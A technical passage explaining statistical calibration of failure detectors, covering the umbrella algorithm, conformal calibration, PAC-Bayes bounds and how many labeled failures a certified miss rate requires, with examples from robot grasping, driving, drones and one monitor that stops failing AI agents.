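A threshold set on the scorer's own training data can give a miss rate far above the target. Tong and colleagues used 498 tumor samples from patients with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. Of these, 176 were high-risk, and missing a high-risk sample was treated as the serious error. They set α = δ = 0.1. A random forest with its threshold tuned on its training data missed 53% of held-out high-risk samples on average and exceeded the 10% target in every random split. With the umbrella algorithm, it missed 5% on average and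 exceeded 10% in 11% of the splits. Each test set contained only about 44 high-risk samples, so chance variation accounts for some of that 11%. The umbrella algorithm also raised the share of lower-risk samples wrongly flagged from 0.3% to 12.9%.

Modern neural networks can also exceed the desired error level, even when their overall accuracy is high. In *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) classified molecules as harmful or harmless, and leading networks could exceed the level in 70–90% of repeated experiments. Thresholds chosen by the umbrella algorithm on the network scores kept the error at the level they had set. They also warn that controlling the error only on average, as conformal calibration does, can leave a chance of around 50% that the actual error is above the target.

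### Testing every rank without a correction

The umbrella algorithm's condition on the rank, P(Bin(n, α) ≤ r − 1) ≤ δ, is the same test that certifies a fixed threshold with r − 1 misses. The algorithm therefore picks the highest calibration score whose exact bound, computed as if the threshold had been fixed in advance, meets the target.

However, the number of misses varies from sample to sample if the engineer fixes the threshold first, whereas if the engineer fixes the rank, the threshold varies and the number of misses is always r − 1. This is why the guarantee needs the separate proof above. The umbrella algorithm uses all 60 failures both to choose the threshold and to certify it, instead of splitting them, so the lowest attainable limit stays at 4.9%.

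The umbrella algorithm can compare all 60 ranks without dividing δ by 60, because the miss rate never falls as the threshold rises. Every threshold with a true miss rate above the target therefore lies above q. If any such threshold passes the test, few calibration failures score below it, and at least as few score below q. So a bad threshold can be certified only if too few calibration failures score below q, which happens with probability at most δ. Five separate detectors have no such ordering. Each can pass wrongly because of a different chance event, so their error probabilities add up. This is why testing five detectors and deploying one that passed required dividing δ by five.

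The problem returns when the choices can no longer be ordered on a single scale, as when an engineer uses the calibration failures to choose between two scorers or to shape a threshold that varies during the rollout. Fan and colleagues faced this when they needed separate thresholds for two groups of people. They also used order statistics, but had to determine both thresholds together, which made the theory much more complicated than for one threshold.

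Changing α after looking at the scores is a subtler mistake. Suppose a threshold at the lowest of 60 failure scores would cause too many false alarms, so the engineer switches to the second-lowest score and reports a miss rate of at most 7.7% instead of 4.9%. Each claim has at most a 5% chance of being false if the engineer committed to it beforehand. But the chance that at least one of them is false is 7.6%, so an engineer who chooses between them after seeing the scores may have as much as a 7.6% chance of making a false claim. Tong and colleagues' NP-ROC band plots certified type I error against the achievable type II error and is meant to help users choose α from the data. Its guarantee applies to each value of α separately, so a user who wants a certificate should choose α from one data set and calibrate on another.

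### How to divide the failures

Failures used to train the scorer can't also be used for calibration. Tong and colleagues split them equally by default, so a team with 120 labeled failures would train on 60 and calibrate on 60. More training failures usually improve the scorer, while more calibration failures allow a higher rank and a less cautious threshold. The split affects only the false-alarm rate, provided enough failures remain for calibration.

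Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, proposed using the data to choose how to divide the prioritized class between training and setting the threshold. They tried nine proportions, from 10% to 90% for training. For each, they trained a classifier on part of the lower-priority class, measured the type II error on the rest and averaged it over several such divisions. They then chose the proportion with the lowest average. In their simulations, this reduced the type II error compared with equal halves, most clearly when the prioritized class had about a hundred items. The best share for training tended to increase as that class grew, because setting the threshold takes most of the items in a small sample.

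A user who picks the proportion anew for each data set loses the guarantee, because the prioritized items then influence how many of them are used to set the threshold. The researchers' solution is to choose the proportion on one data set and keep it for the rest. A robotics team could likewise choose the proportion using failures from an earlier version of the policy.

A scorer trained only on successful rollouts, such as FIPER, avoids the tradeoff because all of the labeled failures can go to calibration. The same is true of a detector that a team gets from elsewhere, as long as its developers did not train it on those failures.

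### Majority votes over several splits

With a single random split, the threshold depends on which failures land in the calibration group. Tong and colleagues allow the user to repeat the procedure with several random splits and combine the resulting classifiers by majority vote. For a robot, five splits would produce five detectors, and the alarm would go off if at least three of them flagged a failure.

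The proof covers only one split, but simulations suggest that voting across several splits makes the procedure safer and more stable. The researchers generated 2,000 data sets from two models, applied six classification methods and used up to 15 splits, with α = δ = 0.05. With one split, the type I error exceeded 5% in 2.0% to 3.6% of the data sets, depending on the method and model. With 15 splits, it did so in at most 0.5%. The type II error hardly changed on average but varied less. For logistic regression on one of the models, its standard deviation fell from 5.2 to 3.8 percentage points.

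The provable general bound is much weaker. The vote misses a rollout only if at least half of the detectors miss it, so its miss rate is at most twice the detectors' average miss rate. If each of five detectors has a miss rate of at most 5%, the vote's is at most 10%. Each of the five certificates can be false with probability 5%, so this limit holds with only 75% confidence. The vote would come near this worst case only if the detectors missed largely the same rollouts in an unfortunate arrangement, and nothing suggests that they do in practice. But a certificate based on simulation doesn't carry the same guarantee as one based on proof.

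A team that wants both can average the scores of several scorers into a single failure score, then calibrate the threshold on failures that none of the scorers trained on. The one-split proof applies directly, but this approach requires a separate set of calibration failures.

### Fewer failures under a Gaussian assumption

The umbrella algorithm abstains when it has too few failures because it assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution. Stronger assumptions can remove the minimum number of failures. Tong, Xia and colleagues worked this out for linear discriminant analysis, which assumes that the features of both classes are Gaussian with different means and the same covariance. The score is a weighted sum of the features, so the failure scores are also Gaussian, and their mean and standard deviation determine their whole distribution.

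The threshold that misses exactly a fraction α of failures would be the mean failure score minus z standard deviations, where z is the 1 − α quantile of the standard normal distribution (1.645 for α = 0.05). Since neither the mean nor the standard deviation is known, the method uses cautious estimates of both. In robot terms, the threshold is

h = W̄ − t · S/√n − z · σ⁺.

W̄ and S are the mean and standard deviation of the n calibration scores, and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The second term allows for error in the estimated mean. σ⁺ is an upper limit on the standard deviation, which the method computes from the training data. This limit is reliable only when the training sample is large enough. The researchers say this condition is impossible to check but comfortable to assume in many applications.

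In their experiments, the Gaussian method could set a threshold with too few examples for the umbrella algorithm, but its type II error was high. One data set contained gene measurements from 118 breast cancer patients, 75 of them in the prioritized class. They trained on two thirds of the patients and used half of the prioritized ones in that training set, 25 patients, to choose the threshold. With δ = 0.1, the umbrella algorithm returned no threshold for any target from 5% to 8%. The Gaussian method returned one for every target, and its observed type I error exceeded the target in fewer than 3% of the repetitions, but its type II error was 66% at the 5% target. At 9%, where the umbrella algorithm first returned a threshold, its type II error was 45%, compared with 54% for the Gaussian method.

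The gap was sometimes much larger in simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 features. Although the data were Gaussian, the Gaussian threshold had type II errors of 82% and 75% in two of the three settings, compared with 25% and 33% for the umbrella threshold. Its errors were so high because the upper limit on the standard deviation had become very loose. The researchers recommend the umbrella algorithm whenever the prioritized class has enough items and the score uses more than a few features.

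A robot's failure scores are unlikely to be Gaussian. They are maxima over a rollout, many detectors confine them to the range from 0 to 1, and different failure modes can produce different scores. Suppose 92% of failures are failed grasps with scores close to 0.8, and the other 8% are wrong-object picks with scores near 0.2. The probability that ten calibration failures are all failed grasps is 0.43. A Gaussian fit to those ten scores would put the threshold far above 0.2, so the detector would miss every wrong-object failure, which is 8% of all failures. A certificate of a 5% miss rate would therefore be false at least 43% of the time, although the method is supposed to limit such errors to 5%. The umbrella algorithm would return no threshold for ten failures and a 5% target.

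### Successes mislabeled as failures

Label errors are a practical concern when a video model does the labeling, as it did for Podolinsky and colleagues. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, studied the umbrella algorithm when some items labeled as the prioritized class, here failures, do not belong to it. Let m₀ be the share of labeled failures that really are failures, and m₁ the share of labeled successes that really are failures. With perfect labels, m₀ is 1 and m₁ is 0. Their model assumes that mislabeled rollouts are a random selection, so a success mislabeled as a failure has the same score distribution as any other success.

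Under this model, the unadjusted algorithm remains safe because the successes mixed in with the calibration failures mostly have low scores. They push the threshold down, so the detector misses fewer failures than the certificate allows but raises more false alarms. With the bell-curve scores and 15% successes among the labeled failures, a threshold that misses 5% of the labeled failures misses only 0.6% of the real ones. It also raises false alarms on 70% of successes, compared with 36% at the ideal threshold.

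The corrected algorithm estimates how far the labels exaggerate the miss rate. At a threshold h, the miss rate among labeled failures is higher than the true miss rate by

D(h) = (1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁) × [P(M < h | labeled success) − P(M < h | labeled failure)].

This follows from writing each labeled group as a mixture of real failures and real successes and solving for the true miss rate. Apart from m₀ and m₁, the right-hand side contains only quantities an engineer can estimate from the imperfect labels. In the bell-curve example with m₀ = 0.85 and m₁ = 0.15, the ideal threshold misses 13.8% of the labeled failures. Subtracting D, which is 8.8 percentage points, gives the true miss rate of 5%.

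The algorithm divides the labeled failures into three groups, one to train the scorer, one to provide the candidate thresholds and one to estimate D. For each rank r, it computes the exact binomial bound for r − 1 misses and subtracts the estimate of D. It then selects the highest rank at which the result is at most α. When the labels are perfect, the correction is zero and the algorithm reduces to the original. The correction can only raise the threshold.

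Users rarely know m₀ and m₁. If they assume too much noise, the correction is too large and the threshold too high, so the true miss rate can exceed the target. Assuming too little only leaves some unnecessary false alarms. Yao and colleagues found that even estimates that are correct on average do not preserve the guarantee, because they overstate the noise about half the time. They therefore require deliberate underestimates, which they expect experts in the field to supply. The estimate of D also varies from sample to sample, so they aim only for a violation probability near δ.

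A person could provide the underestimate by re-watching a random sample of labeled failures. If 8 out of 100 are actually successes, the exact 95% lower limit on the noise is about 4%, so the engineer can use 0.96 for m₀ and 0 for m₁. The 5% chance that this limit is too high adds to the risk of a false certificate. The correction is hardly worthwhile for a few dozen calibration failures, because a person can re-watch all of them in an hour or two and discard the mislabeled ones. It makes more sense when there are thousands of labels.

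The assumption of random labeling errors matters most for the opposite mistake, a real failure labeled as a success. Leaving these failures out of the calibration set does no harm if they are a random selection. But a video model is more likely to mislabel subtle failures, such as an object placed slightly off target, and the detector may well miss the same ones. Suppose the labeler marks 10% of all failures as successes and the detector misses all of these. A threshold with a 5% miss rate on the remaining failures then has a true miss rate of 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. Neither version of the algorithm can detect this from the labels alone, so the engineer also has to check some of the labeled successes.

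## Average and high-probability guarantees: conformal calibration on labeled failures

For a 5% target, the umbrella algorithm needs at least 59 calibration failures to return a threshold. Conformal calibration needs only 19 because its guarantee is weaker. A certificate limits the miss rate of the specific detector a team has calibrated, with a stated risk of being false. Conformal calibration limits only the average miss probability over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn.

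### Ranking a new failure among the old ones

Suppose a team has n calibration failures and the robot then fails again. If the n + 1 failures are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. A detector with its threshold at the r-th lowest calibration score misses the new failure if the new score is among the r lowest of the n + 1, which has probability r/(n + 1). A threshold at the lowest calibration score therefore gives a miss probability of 1/(n + 1). The conformal rule picks the largest r for which r/(n + 1) is at most α.

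With the ten invented mushroom failures, setting the threshold at the lowest score, 0.31, gives an average miss probability of 1/11, or 9.1%. Raising it to the second-lowest score, 0.48, increases the average miss probability to 18.2% but reduces false alarms from five of the ten successes to three. The 95% certified upper limits on the miss probability at these thresholds are 25.9% and 39.4%.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that this calculation works separately within any category of examples, including a single label. He argues for doing so because a predictor with a 5% error rate might err for 10% of men and no women, and both groups could then object to the 5% figure. Likewise, calibrating a failure detector on failures alone gives a guarantee on its miss rate, not just its overall error rate.

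### Luo and colleagues' warning system

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, brought the method to robot warning systems. They first posted the work in 2021 and revised it in 2024. In their setup, a simulator or learned model predicts what will happen next, and a safety score summarizes the prediction, for example as the distance to the nearest car. A low safety score means danger, so it runs in the opposite direction to a failure score. The calibration data are n past situations that really did become unsafe. For each new situation the system does the following:

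1. Count the calibration scores that are lower than the new score, and call the count a.
2. Draw a whole number U at random between 0 and the number of calibration scores that tie with the new one.
3. Compute q = (a + U + 1)/(n + 1).
4. Warn if q ≤ 1 − ε, where ε is a setting.

A value of q near 1 means the new situation looks safer than almost all the unsafe ones. If the new situation is unsafe and exchangeable with the others, q is equally likely to be any of the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1. At most ε(n + 1) + 1 of these values exceed 1 − ε, so the system fails to warn with probability at most ε + 1/(n + 1). To meet a target α, Luo and colleagues therefore set ε to α − 1/(n + 1).

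With 30 unsafe examples and a 5% target, ε is 1.8%. The system gives no warning only when q = 1, meaning the new situation looks safer than all 30 examples. For an unsafe situation, the probability of this is 1/31, or 3.2%, the same as for a detector with its threshold at the lowest failure score. With 19 or fewer examples, ε is zero or negative and the system warns every time. The rank rule still works with exactly 19, since it accepts an average of exactly 5%. Luo and colleagues recommend about 30 unsafe examples for a 5% target.

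### The driving and grasping experiments

The driving tests used 952 recorded twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore in the nuScenes data set and about 16,000 scenes from a Lyft data set. An existing trajectory predictor, Trajectron++, forecast where nearby road users would go. The safety score was a distance, weighted so that a road user straight ahead counted as closer than one equally far to the side. Trajectories within a scene are correlated, so the researchers drew only one from each. This left 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration in nuScenes and about 50 in the Lyft data.

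The miss rate, averaged over 100 random splits, stayed within the theoretical limit and within one or two percentage points of the chosen setting. False alarms on nuScenes were well below 1%. Luo and colleagues also deleted safe examples to raise the share of unsafe ones. The results hardly changed, as expected, because the method calibrates only on unsafe examples. A robotics team can therefore provoke failures to collect more of them, provided they resemble the failures in deployment.

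For grasping, the researchers used synthetic objects from the DexNet collection and a published network that estimates the probability that a grasp will succeed. With ε = 0.05, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. With ε = 0.1, the rates were 10% and 4%. When the researchers blended the network's output with random noise, the miss rate stayed within its limit, but false alarms rose with the share of noise, reaching 90% to 95% with pure noise.

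The miss rate varied around these averages from one split to the next. On the Lyft data at ε = 0.04, the variance was 0.0019, which Luo and colleagues call very low, but this is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, larger than the 4% setting itself. Some of this variation is measurement noise, because a test split of the same size as the calibration split also contains only about 50 unsafe examples. For 50 calibration and 50 test examples, theory gives a variance of about 0.0015 at a 4% average, and about half of that comes from the draw of the calibration examples. That half reflects real differences between the detectors, and a team that calibrates once keeps whatever miss rate its draw produced.

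### How far one detector can be from the average

The spread can be worked out exactly. Replace each calibration score by the share of all possible failures that score below it. If the scores are continuous, these shares are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. A detector with its threshold at the r-th lowest score misses exactly the failures that score below it, so its true miss rate is the r-th smallest of n such numbers. The distribution of that number is

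Beta(r, n + 1 − r), with mean r/(n + 1).

This is the same Beta distribution that gives the exact binomial bound for r − 1 misses. The conformal guarantee is its mean, and the certificate is its 1 − δ quantile. Vovk states the equivalent binomial condition, which is also necessary when the scores are continuous.

With the threshold at the lowest score, the true miss rate is above x only if all n numbers are above x, which has probability (1 − x)ⁿ. For 30 failures, the mean miss rate is 3.2%, but the probability that the true miss rate is above 5% is 0.95³⁰ = 0.21. About one team in five that follows the conformal rule with 30 failures will therefore deploy a detector that misses more than 5% of failures, and one in twenty will deploy one that misses more than 9.5%.

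The table applies the conformal rule for a 5% target to larger sets of failures.

| Calibration failures | Threshold | Average miss probability | Chance that the true miss rate is above 5% | Miss rate exceeded in one draw out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Lowest score | 5.0% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 30 | Lowest score | 3.2% | 21% | 9.5% |
| 59 | 3rd lowest | 5.0% | 43% | 10.3% |
| 99 | 5th lowest | 5.0% | 44% | 9.0% |
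| 499 | 25th lowest | 5.0% | 48% | 6.7% |

As with the naive threshold, more labeled failures do not make the detector less likely to exceed its target miss rate, because the rule raises the threshold until the average miss rate is back at 5%. More failures only reduce the size of the excess, as the last column shows.

In return, the conformal rule raises fewer false alarms. With 60 failures and the bell-curve scores from earlier, it sets its threshold at the third-lowest score, and its median false-alarm rate is 38%, compared with 61% for the umbrella algorithm.

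### Converting one guarantee into the other

A certificate implies an average guarantee. When the certificate is true, the detector misses a new failure with probability at most α. When it is false, which happens with probability at most δ, the detector might miss every failure. The average miss probability is therefore at most α + δ. For a threshold at the lowest of 59 failure scores, with α = δ = 0.05, this bound is 10%. The true average is 1/60, or 1.7%, because a false certificate is usually wrong by only a few percentage points.

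*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) uses this relation in a monitor for AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a sequence of actions such as searches or calculations. A second model, the verifier, scores each action, and the monitor stops the agent when the scores suggest that its answer will be wrong. The method limits false alarms, in which the monitor stops an agent that would have succeeded. It takes the maximum score of each successful calibration run and chooses the threshold's rank as the umbrella algorithm does.

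To keep the average false-alarm rate below a chosen level, they set α to 90% of that level and δ to 10% of it. For a level of 10%, α is 9% and δ is 1%, which requires at least 49 successful runs. Conformal calibration would need nine for the same average guarantee, so the split is worth using only if the user also wants the certificate. Large sets of runs are easy to produce for language models, and the experiments used a few hundred.

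On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the permitted false-alarm rate was 40%. Stopping the agent whenever the raw verifier score fell below 0.4 caught 84% of failed runs and stopped 60% of successful ones. The rank rule applied to the same scores caught 36% of failed runs and stopped 12% of successful ones. Sadhuka and colleagues then replaced the raw score with an estimate of how much more likely the whole sequence of verifier scores is in a failed run than in a successful one. With this score, the rank rule caught 78% of failed runs and stopped 31% of successful ones.

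They note that a user who prefers to limit missed detections can swap the two classes. The monitor then looks for evidence of success, and a missed detection is a failed run that it wrongly clears.

Markov's inequality can turn an average guarantee into a certificate, but inefficiently. If the miss rate averages 3.2%, the inequality shows that it exceeds 5% in at most 65% of calibration draws, while the exact figure is 21%. Certifying 5% at δ = 0.05 this way requires an average of 0.25%, and hence 399 failures instead of 59. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) applies the same inequality to differences between individual inputs. For a robot with an average miss probability of 3.2%, the inequality would allow up to 32% of failures to occur in situations where the detector's miss probability is 10% or more.

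### Does a certificate need 1/ε² failures?

Luo and colleagues justify the average guarantee mainly by its small appetite for data. They write that conformal calibration needs a number of unsafe examples proportional to 1/ε, where ε is now the target miss rate, while standard analysis of a high-probability guarantee needs a number proportional to 1/ε². They derive the second figure from Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true miss rate of a fixed detector is at most

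observed miss rate + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Even if the detector misses none of the n labeled failures, this limit is at most ε only when n is at least ln(1/δ)/(2ε²). For ε = δ = 0.05, that requires 600 failures, while the exact binomial bound gives the same certificate with 59. For ε = 0.01 and the same δ, this limit requires about 15,000 failures and the exact binomial bound requires 299.

The inequality is correct but loose for small miss rates, because its margin has to cover every possible rate, including 50%, where the number of misses varies most. Among 100 failures, the observed share of misses has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, and 2.2 points if it is 5%. Luo and colleagues describe the inequality as the tightest possible up to constants, which is true for rates in the middle of the range but not near zero. When ε is small, a detector that misses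 no failures needs about ln(1/δ)/ε of them, so the requirement also grows in proportion to 1/ε. It grows at the same rate for a detector that misses a few. When misses are rare, the distribution of their number depends almost entirely on n times the miss rate, so a team that halves both the target and the detector's miss rate needs about twice as many failures, not four times as many.

A high-probability guarantee at δ = 0.05 requires 59 failures, about three times the 19 needed for an average guarantee. Luo and colleagues are right that detecting 30 failures out of 30 cannot establish a 5% miss rate with high confidence, but many laboratories could collect the other 29 failures in a few more days of testing.

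The loose version is still in use. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives its guarantee for a single calibration set from Hoeffding's inequality, and Colombo starts from the same bound. Vovk gives both this form and an exact one, and calls the Hoeffding form "somewhat crude". An engineer who used the Hoeffding form would greatly underestimate what 30 failures can certify. With the threshold at the lowest of 30 failure scores and δ = 0.05, it certifies a miss rate of at most 25.6%, while the exact form certifies at most 9.5%.

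### What too few failures cost in false alarms

An average guarantee can be had with any number of failures if the detector raises enough unnecessary alarms. Luo and colleagues prove how many. Any warning rule that uses only the ranking of the scores and has a miss probability of at most ε must have a false-alarm rate of at least

1 − (n + 1)ε.

To see why, suppose the detector tosses a biased coin for each rollout, applying a rank rule with probability γ and otherwise raising the alarm regardless of the score. Unless the rank rule always raises the alarm, it is silent for at least one of the n + 1 places a new failure can take, each of which has probability 1/(n + 1). The miss probability is therefore at least γ/(n + 1), so keeping it at or below ε requires γ to be at most (n + 1)ε. The detector raises the alarm on the remaining 1 − γ of rollouts, including successful ones.

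With ten failures and a 5% target, γ is at most 0.55, so the detector raises the alarm on at least 45% of successes regardless of their scores. In the mushroom example, five of the ten successes score above the lowest failure, so the total false alarm rate is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 72.5%. This detector meets the 5% target on average but raises too many false alarms to be practical. Luo and colleagues conjecture that the limit applies to all warning rules, but they prove it only for rules based on ranks.

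With 19 or more failures and a 5% target, the limit is zero and doesn't restrict the detector. The false-alarm rate then depends on how well the score separates failures from successes. The low false-alarm rates on nuScenes are evidence that the trajectory predictor separated them well, since the theorem allows much higher rates.

### One driver or a whole fleet

Luo and colleagues argue that the right guarantee depends on who relies on it. Most drivers will experience at most one collision, so they have little reason to care whether the warning system's misses come in clusters. A company with a large fleet does, because many of its vehicles could miss dangerous situations at the same time. It might need the stronger guarantee, or it could insure itself against a bad outcome.

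They attribute the clusters to correlated situations in deployment, such as several dangerous moments in one drive. The average guarantee applies to each such moment separately. They treat this as an advantage over high-probability guarantees, for which they assume that all calibration and deployment situations are independent. A certificate needs only that the calibration failures are independent draws from one source, and that each deployment failure on its own comes from the same source and is independent of the calibration failures. The limit on that failure's miss probability then holds. Independence between deployment failures matters only for predicting how the misses will cluster.

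Misses also cluster because all vehicles in the fleet share one threshold, computed from one set of calibration failures. If that set happens to give too high a threshold, every vehicle has the same high miss rate. With 30 calibration failures and the threshold at the lowest score, the detector misses two new failures only if they rank as the two lowest of all 32, which has probability 2/(32 × 31). The probability of missing the first is 1/31, so after one miss, the probability of missing the next failure is 2/32, or 6.3%. This is almost double the original 3.2%, even if the failures are independent.

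If a fleet shares one detector and has 1,000 failures a year, the average guarantee suggests 32 misses. But there is a 21% chance the detector's miss rate is above 5%, which means more than 50 expected misses every year until someone recalibrates it. If a company instead calibrates each of 100 robots on 30 of that robot's own failures, the good and bad calibration sets largely cancel out. The average miss rate across the robots will be close to 3.2%, so the average guarantee describes the company's total well, although some robots will have much higher miss rates than others.

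A single driver can reasonably rely on the average guarantee before the calibration data exist, or as long as nobody knows anything about how they turned out. The 3.2% averages over both of the driver's unknowns, the calibration draw and the next dangerous situation, so it is not the long-run miss rate of the system in the car. A regulator asked to approve that system wants to know the miss rate of this particular detector, so the certificate is the relevant guarantee.

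### PAC-Bayes bounds for a trained predictor

Conformal calibration and the umbrella algorithm both take a finished score and set a threshold. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, instead certified a neural network using the same rollouts that trained it. They relied on PAC-Bayes theory, which covers a network whose weights are drawn at random from a trained probability distribution. The engineer chooses a prior distribution over the weights before seeing the N rollouts, then adjusts it to fit them. With probability at least 1 − δ over the rollouts,

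true error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)),

where KL measures how far the adjusted distribution has moved from the prior. An alarm counts only if it comes before the failure.

The margin in this bound shrinks with the square root of N, as in Hoeffding's inequality. At δ = 0.05 it is at least 22 percentage points for 60 rollouts and 2 points for 10,000, even if training has not changed the weights. The method is therefore suited to simulation. Farid and colleagues used 10,000 simulated environments to train the prior of a drone's failure predictor and another 10,000 to train and certify the final version. For a robot arm, they used 5,000 for each step.

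A bound on the overall rate of wrong predictions can still allow many misses. In the simpler drone setting, the policy failed in 25.3% of simulated flights and the bound on wrong predictions was 12.8%, so a predictor that met the bound could still miss about half of the failures if all its errors were misses. Farid and colleagues therefore derived a bound on a weighted sum, (1 − λ) × miss rate + λ × false-alarm rate. Setting λ to 0 bounds the miss rate alone. Because the true share of failures is unknown, the derivation uses a cautious lower limit on it, which makes the bound loose when the data contain few failures. In simulation, both error rates stayed close to their bounds as the researchers varied the weight on misses.

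The drone used depth images to pick a path through obstacles and needed about half a second to stop, so the predictor had to predict a crash ten images ahead. In a harder setting, the researchers hid some obstacles behind others. The robot arm had to lift one of three mugs from a table, and a grasp also counted as a failure if the gripper hit the mug with a force above 20 newtons. The arm's three policies had different failure rates. The researchers then tested the predictors on real hardware.

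| Setting | Bound on wrong predictions | Wrong in simulation | Wrong on hardware | Failures missed on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, visible obstacles | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 | 0 of 2 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 | 0 of 9 |
| Mugs, best policy | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 | 0 of 4 |
| Mugs, middle policy | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 | 1 of 7 |
| Mugs, worst policy | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 | 1 of 12 |

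The simulated error rates are about two to three percentage points below the bounds, which is tight for a guarantee on a neural network. The hardware trials are too few to test the bounds. With the middle policy, there were four errors in 30 trials, or 13.3%, slightly above the limit of 13.0%. The researchers attribute this to the small number of trials and to differences between simulated and real camera images. The hardware evidence on misses is even weaker. By the exact binomial formula, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 28% for the nine hidden-obstacle crashes and 78% for the two crashes in the easier setting.

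Farid and colleagues also tried conformal prediction on a small artificial problem in which a predictor sees only part of what determines failure. With a 5% target, the average miss rate was below 5% at every sample size tested, but the one-standard-deviation error bars extended above it. Many individual predictors therefore exceeded the target, as the Beta distribution implies.

They describe reducing the share of such predictors as non-trivial for conformal prediction, whereas a PAC-Bayes user can simply lower δ. For a single threshold, however, choosing a lower-ranked calibration score is enough. With 100 calibration failures and a 5% target, the conformal rule sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, and the true miss rate has a 44% probability of exceeding 5%. Using the second-lowest score reduces that probability to 3.7% but raises the false-alarm rate.

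## How many labeled failures a useful guarantee needs

The minimum number of failures a certificate requires depends only on the target α, the risk δ and the number of misses the engineer will tolerate, so a team can calculate it before recording any rollouts. With only that many failures, however, a good detector often fails the test, and a threshold low enough to guarantee a pass may stop the robot in nearly a quarter of the attempts that would have succeeded.

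### The minimum

The safest threshold the umbrella algorithm can return is the lowest of the n calibration scores. As the previous section showed, the true miss rate at that threshold is above α with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, and the certificate requires this probability to be at most δ. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − α) ≤ ln δ, and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative, reverses the inequality:

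n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For α = δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 2.996/0.0513 = 58.4, so the minimum is 59. A detector with a frozen threshold also needs at least 59 labeled failures to pass, even if it misses none of them. Tolerating k misses, or setting the threshold at the (k + 1)-th lowest score, requires the smallest n for which P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) ≤ δ.

| Target α | Risk δ | No misses | One miss | Two misses | Three misses |
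|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 1% | 10% | 230 | 388 | 531 | 667 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
| 5% | 10% | 45 | 77 | 105 | 132 |
| 10% | 5% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| 10% | 10% | 22 | 38 | 52 | 65 |
| 20% | 5% | 14 | 22 | 30 | 37 |
| 20% | 10% | 11 | 18 | 25 | 32 |

Tong and colleagues derive the same formula, but the preprint of their paper swaps the minimums in two examples. It gives 45 failures for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and 29 for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. The correct minimums are 29 and 45, respectively. The first error only requires more failures than necessary, but the second is dangerous because a team that calibrated on 29 failures for a 5% target miss rate would have a 23% chance of exceeding it, not 10%.

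Reducing the risk δ that the guarantee fails takes fewer extra labeled failures than reducing the target miss rate α by the same factor, because the minimum number needed is roughly ln(1/δ)/α. Cutting δ from 5% to 1% with α at 5% raises the minimum from 59 to 90, while cutting α from 5% to 1% with δ at 5% raises it to 299. Tong and colleagues advise users with too few examples to increase either α or δ.

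A detector whose threshold is the lowest of 30 labeled failure scores has a certified miss rate of at most 9.5% at δ = 0.05 and at most 5% at δ = 0.21. The engineer may report both bounds, because neither depends on the scores.

### The chance that a good detector passes

Suppose a team has frozen its detector and wants to certify a 5% miss rate at δ = 0.05. It can use any of the four tests in that row of the table, provided it picks one before testing. All four limit the chance of certifying a bad detector to 5%, but they differ in how often they pass a good one.

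| True miss rate | 59 failures, no misses | 93 failures, at most one | 124 failures, at most two | 153 failures, at most three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| 1% | 55% | 76% | 87% | 93% |
| 2% | 30% | 44% | 55% | 63% |
| 3% | 17% | 23% | 28% | 32% |

A detector with a 1% miss rate, one-fifth of the 5% target, has only a 55% chance of passing the smallest test, because it must catch all 59 failures (0.99⁵⁹ = 0.55). A test with 93 failures allows one miss, which raises the chance of passing to 76% (0.99⁹³ + 93 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹² = 0.76).

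A detector with a true miss rate of 2% is also well below the target, but even 153 failures give it less than a two-in-three chance of passing. Raising that chance to about 80% takes 234 failures, with up to six misses allowed. A team that expects its detector to be only slightly better than the target therefore needs hundreds of failures or a higher target miss rate. If a detector is rejected, the exact bound still gives an upper limit on its miss rate. For example, one miss in 59 failures certifies a miss rate of at most 7.8%.

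### What the lowest of 59 scores costs in false alarms

A team that lets the umbrella algorithm choose the threshold never fails the test, provided it has at least 59 failures, but its detector typically raises more false alarms than necessary. Suppose successes have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and failures have mean 3, both with standard deviation 1. This score separates the two groups better than the one in the earlier bell-curve example, where the means were only 2 apart. An engineer who knew these distributions would set the threshold at 1.355, which misses exactly 5% of failures and raises false alarms on 9% of successes. With 59 failures, the algorithm sets the threshold at the lowest failure score, which is typically about 0.73, and a threshold there raises false alarms on 23% of successes.

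The 23% is a median over possible calibration sets. Because the lowest score in a sample varies widely, some teams will do much worse.

| Calibration failures | Threshold | Median false-alarm rate | False-alarm rate exceeded in one set out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Lowest score | 23% | 47% |
| 93 | 2nd lowest | 18% | 32% |
| 124 | 3rd lowest | 16% | 26% |
| 153 | 4th lowest | 15% | 23% |
| 500 | 17th lowest | 12% | 15% |

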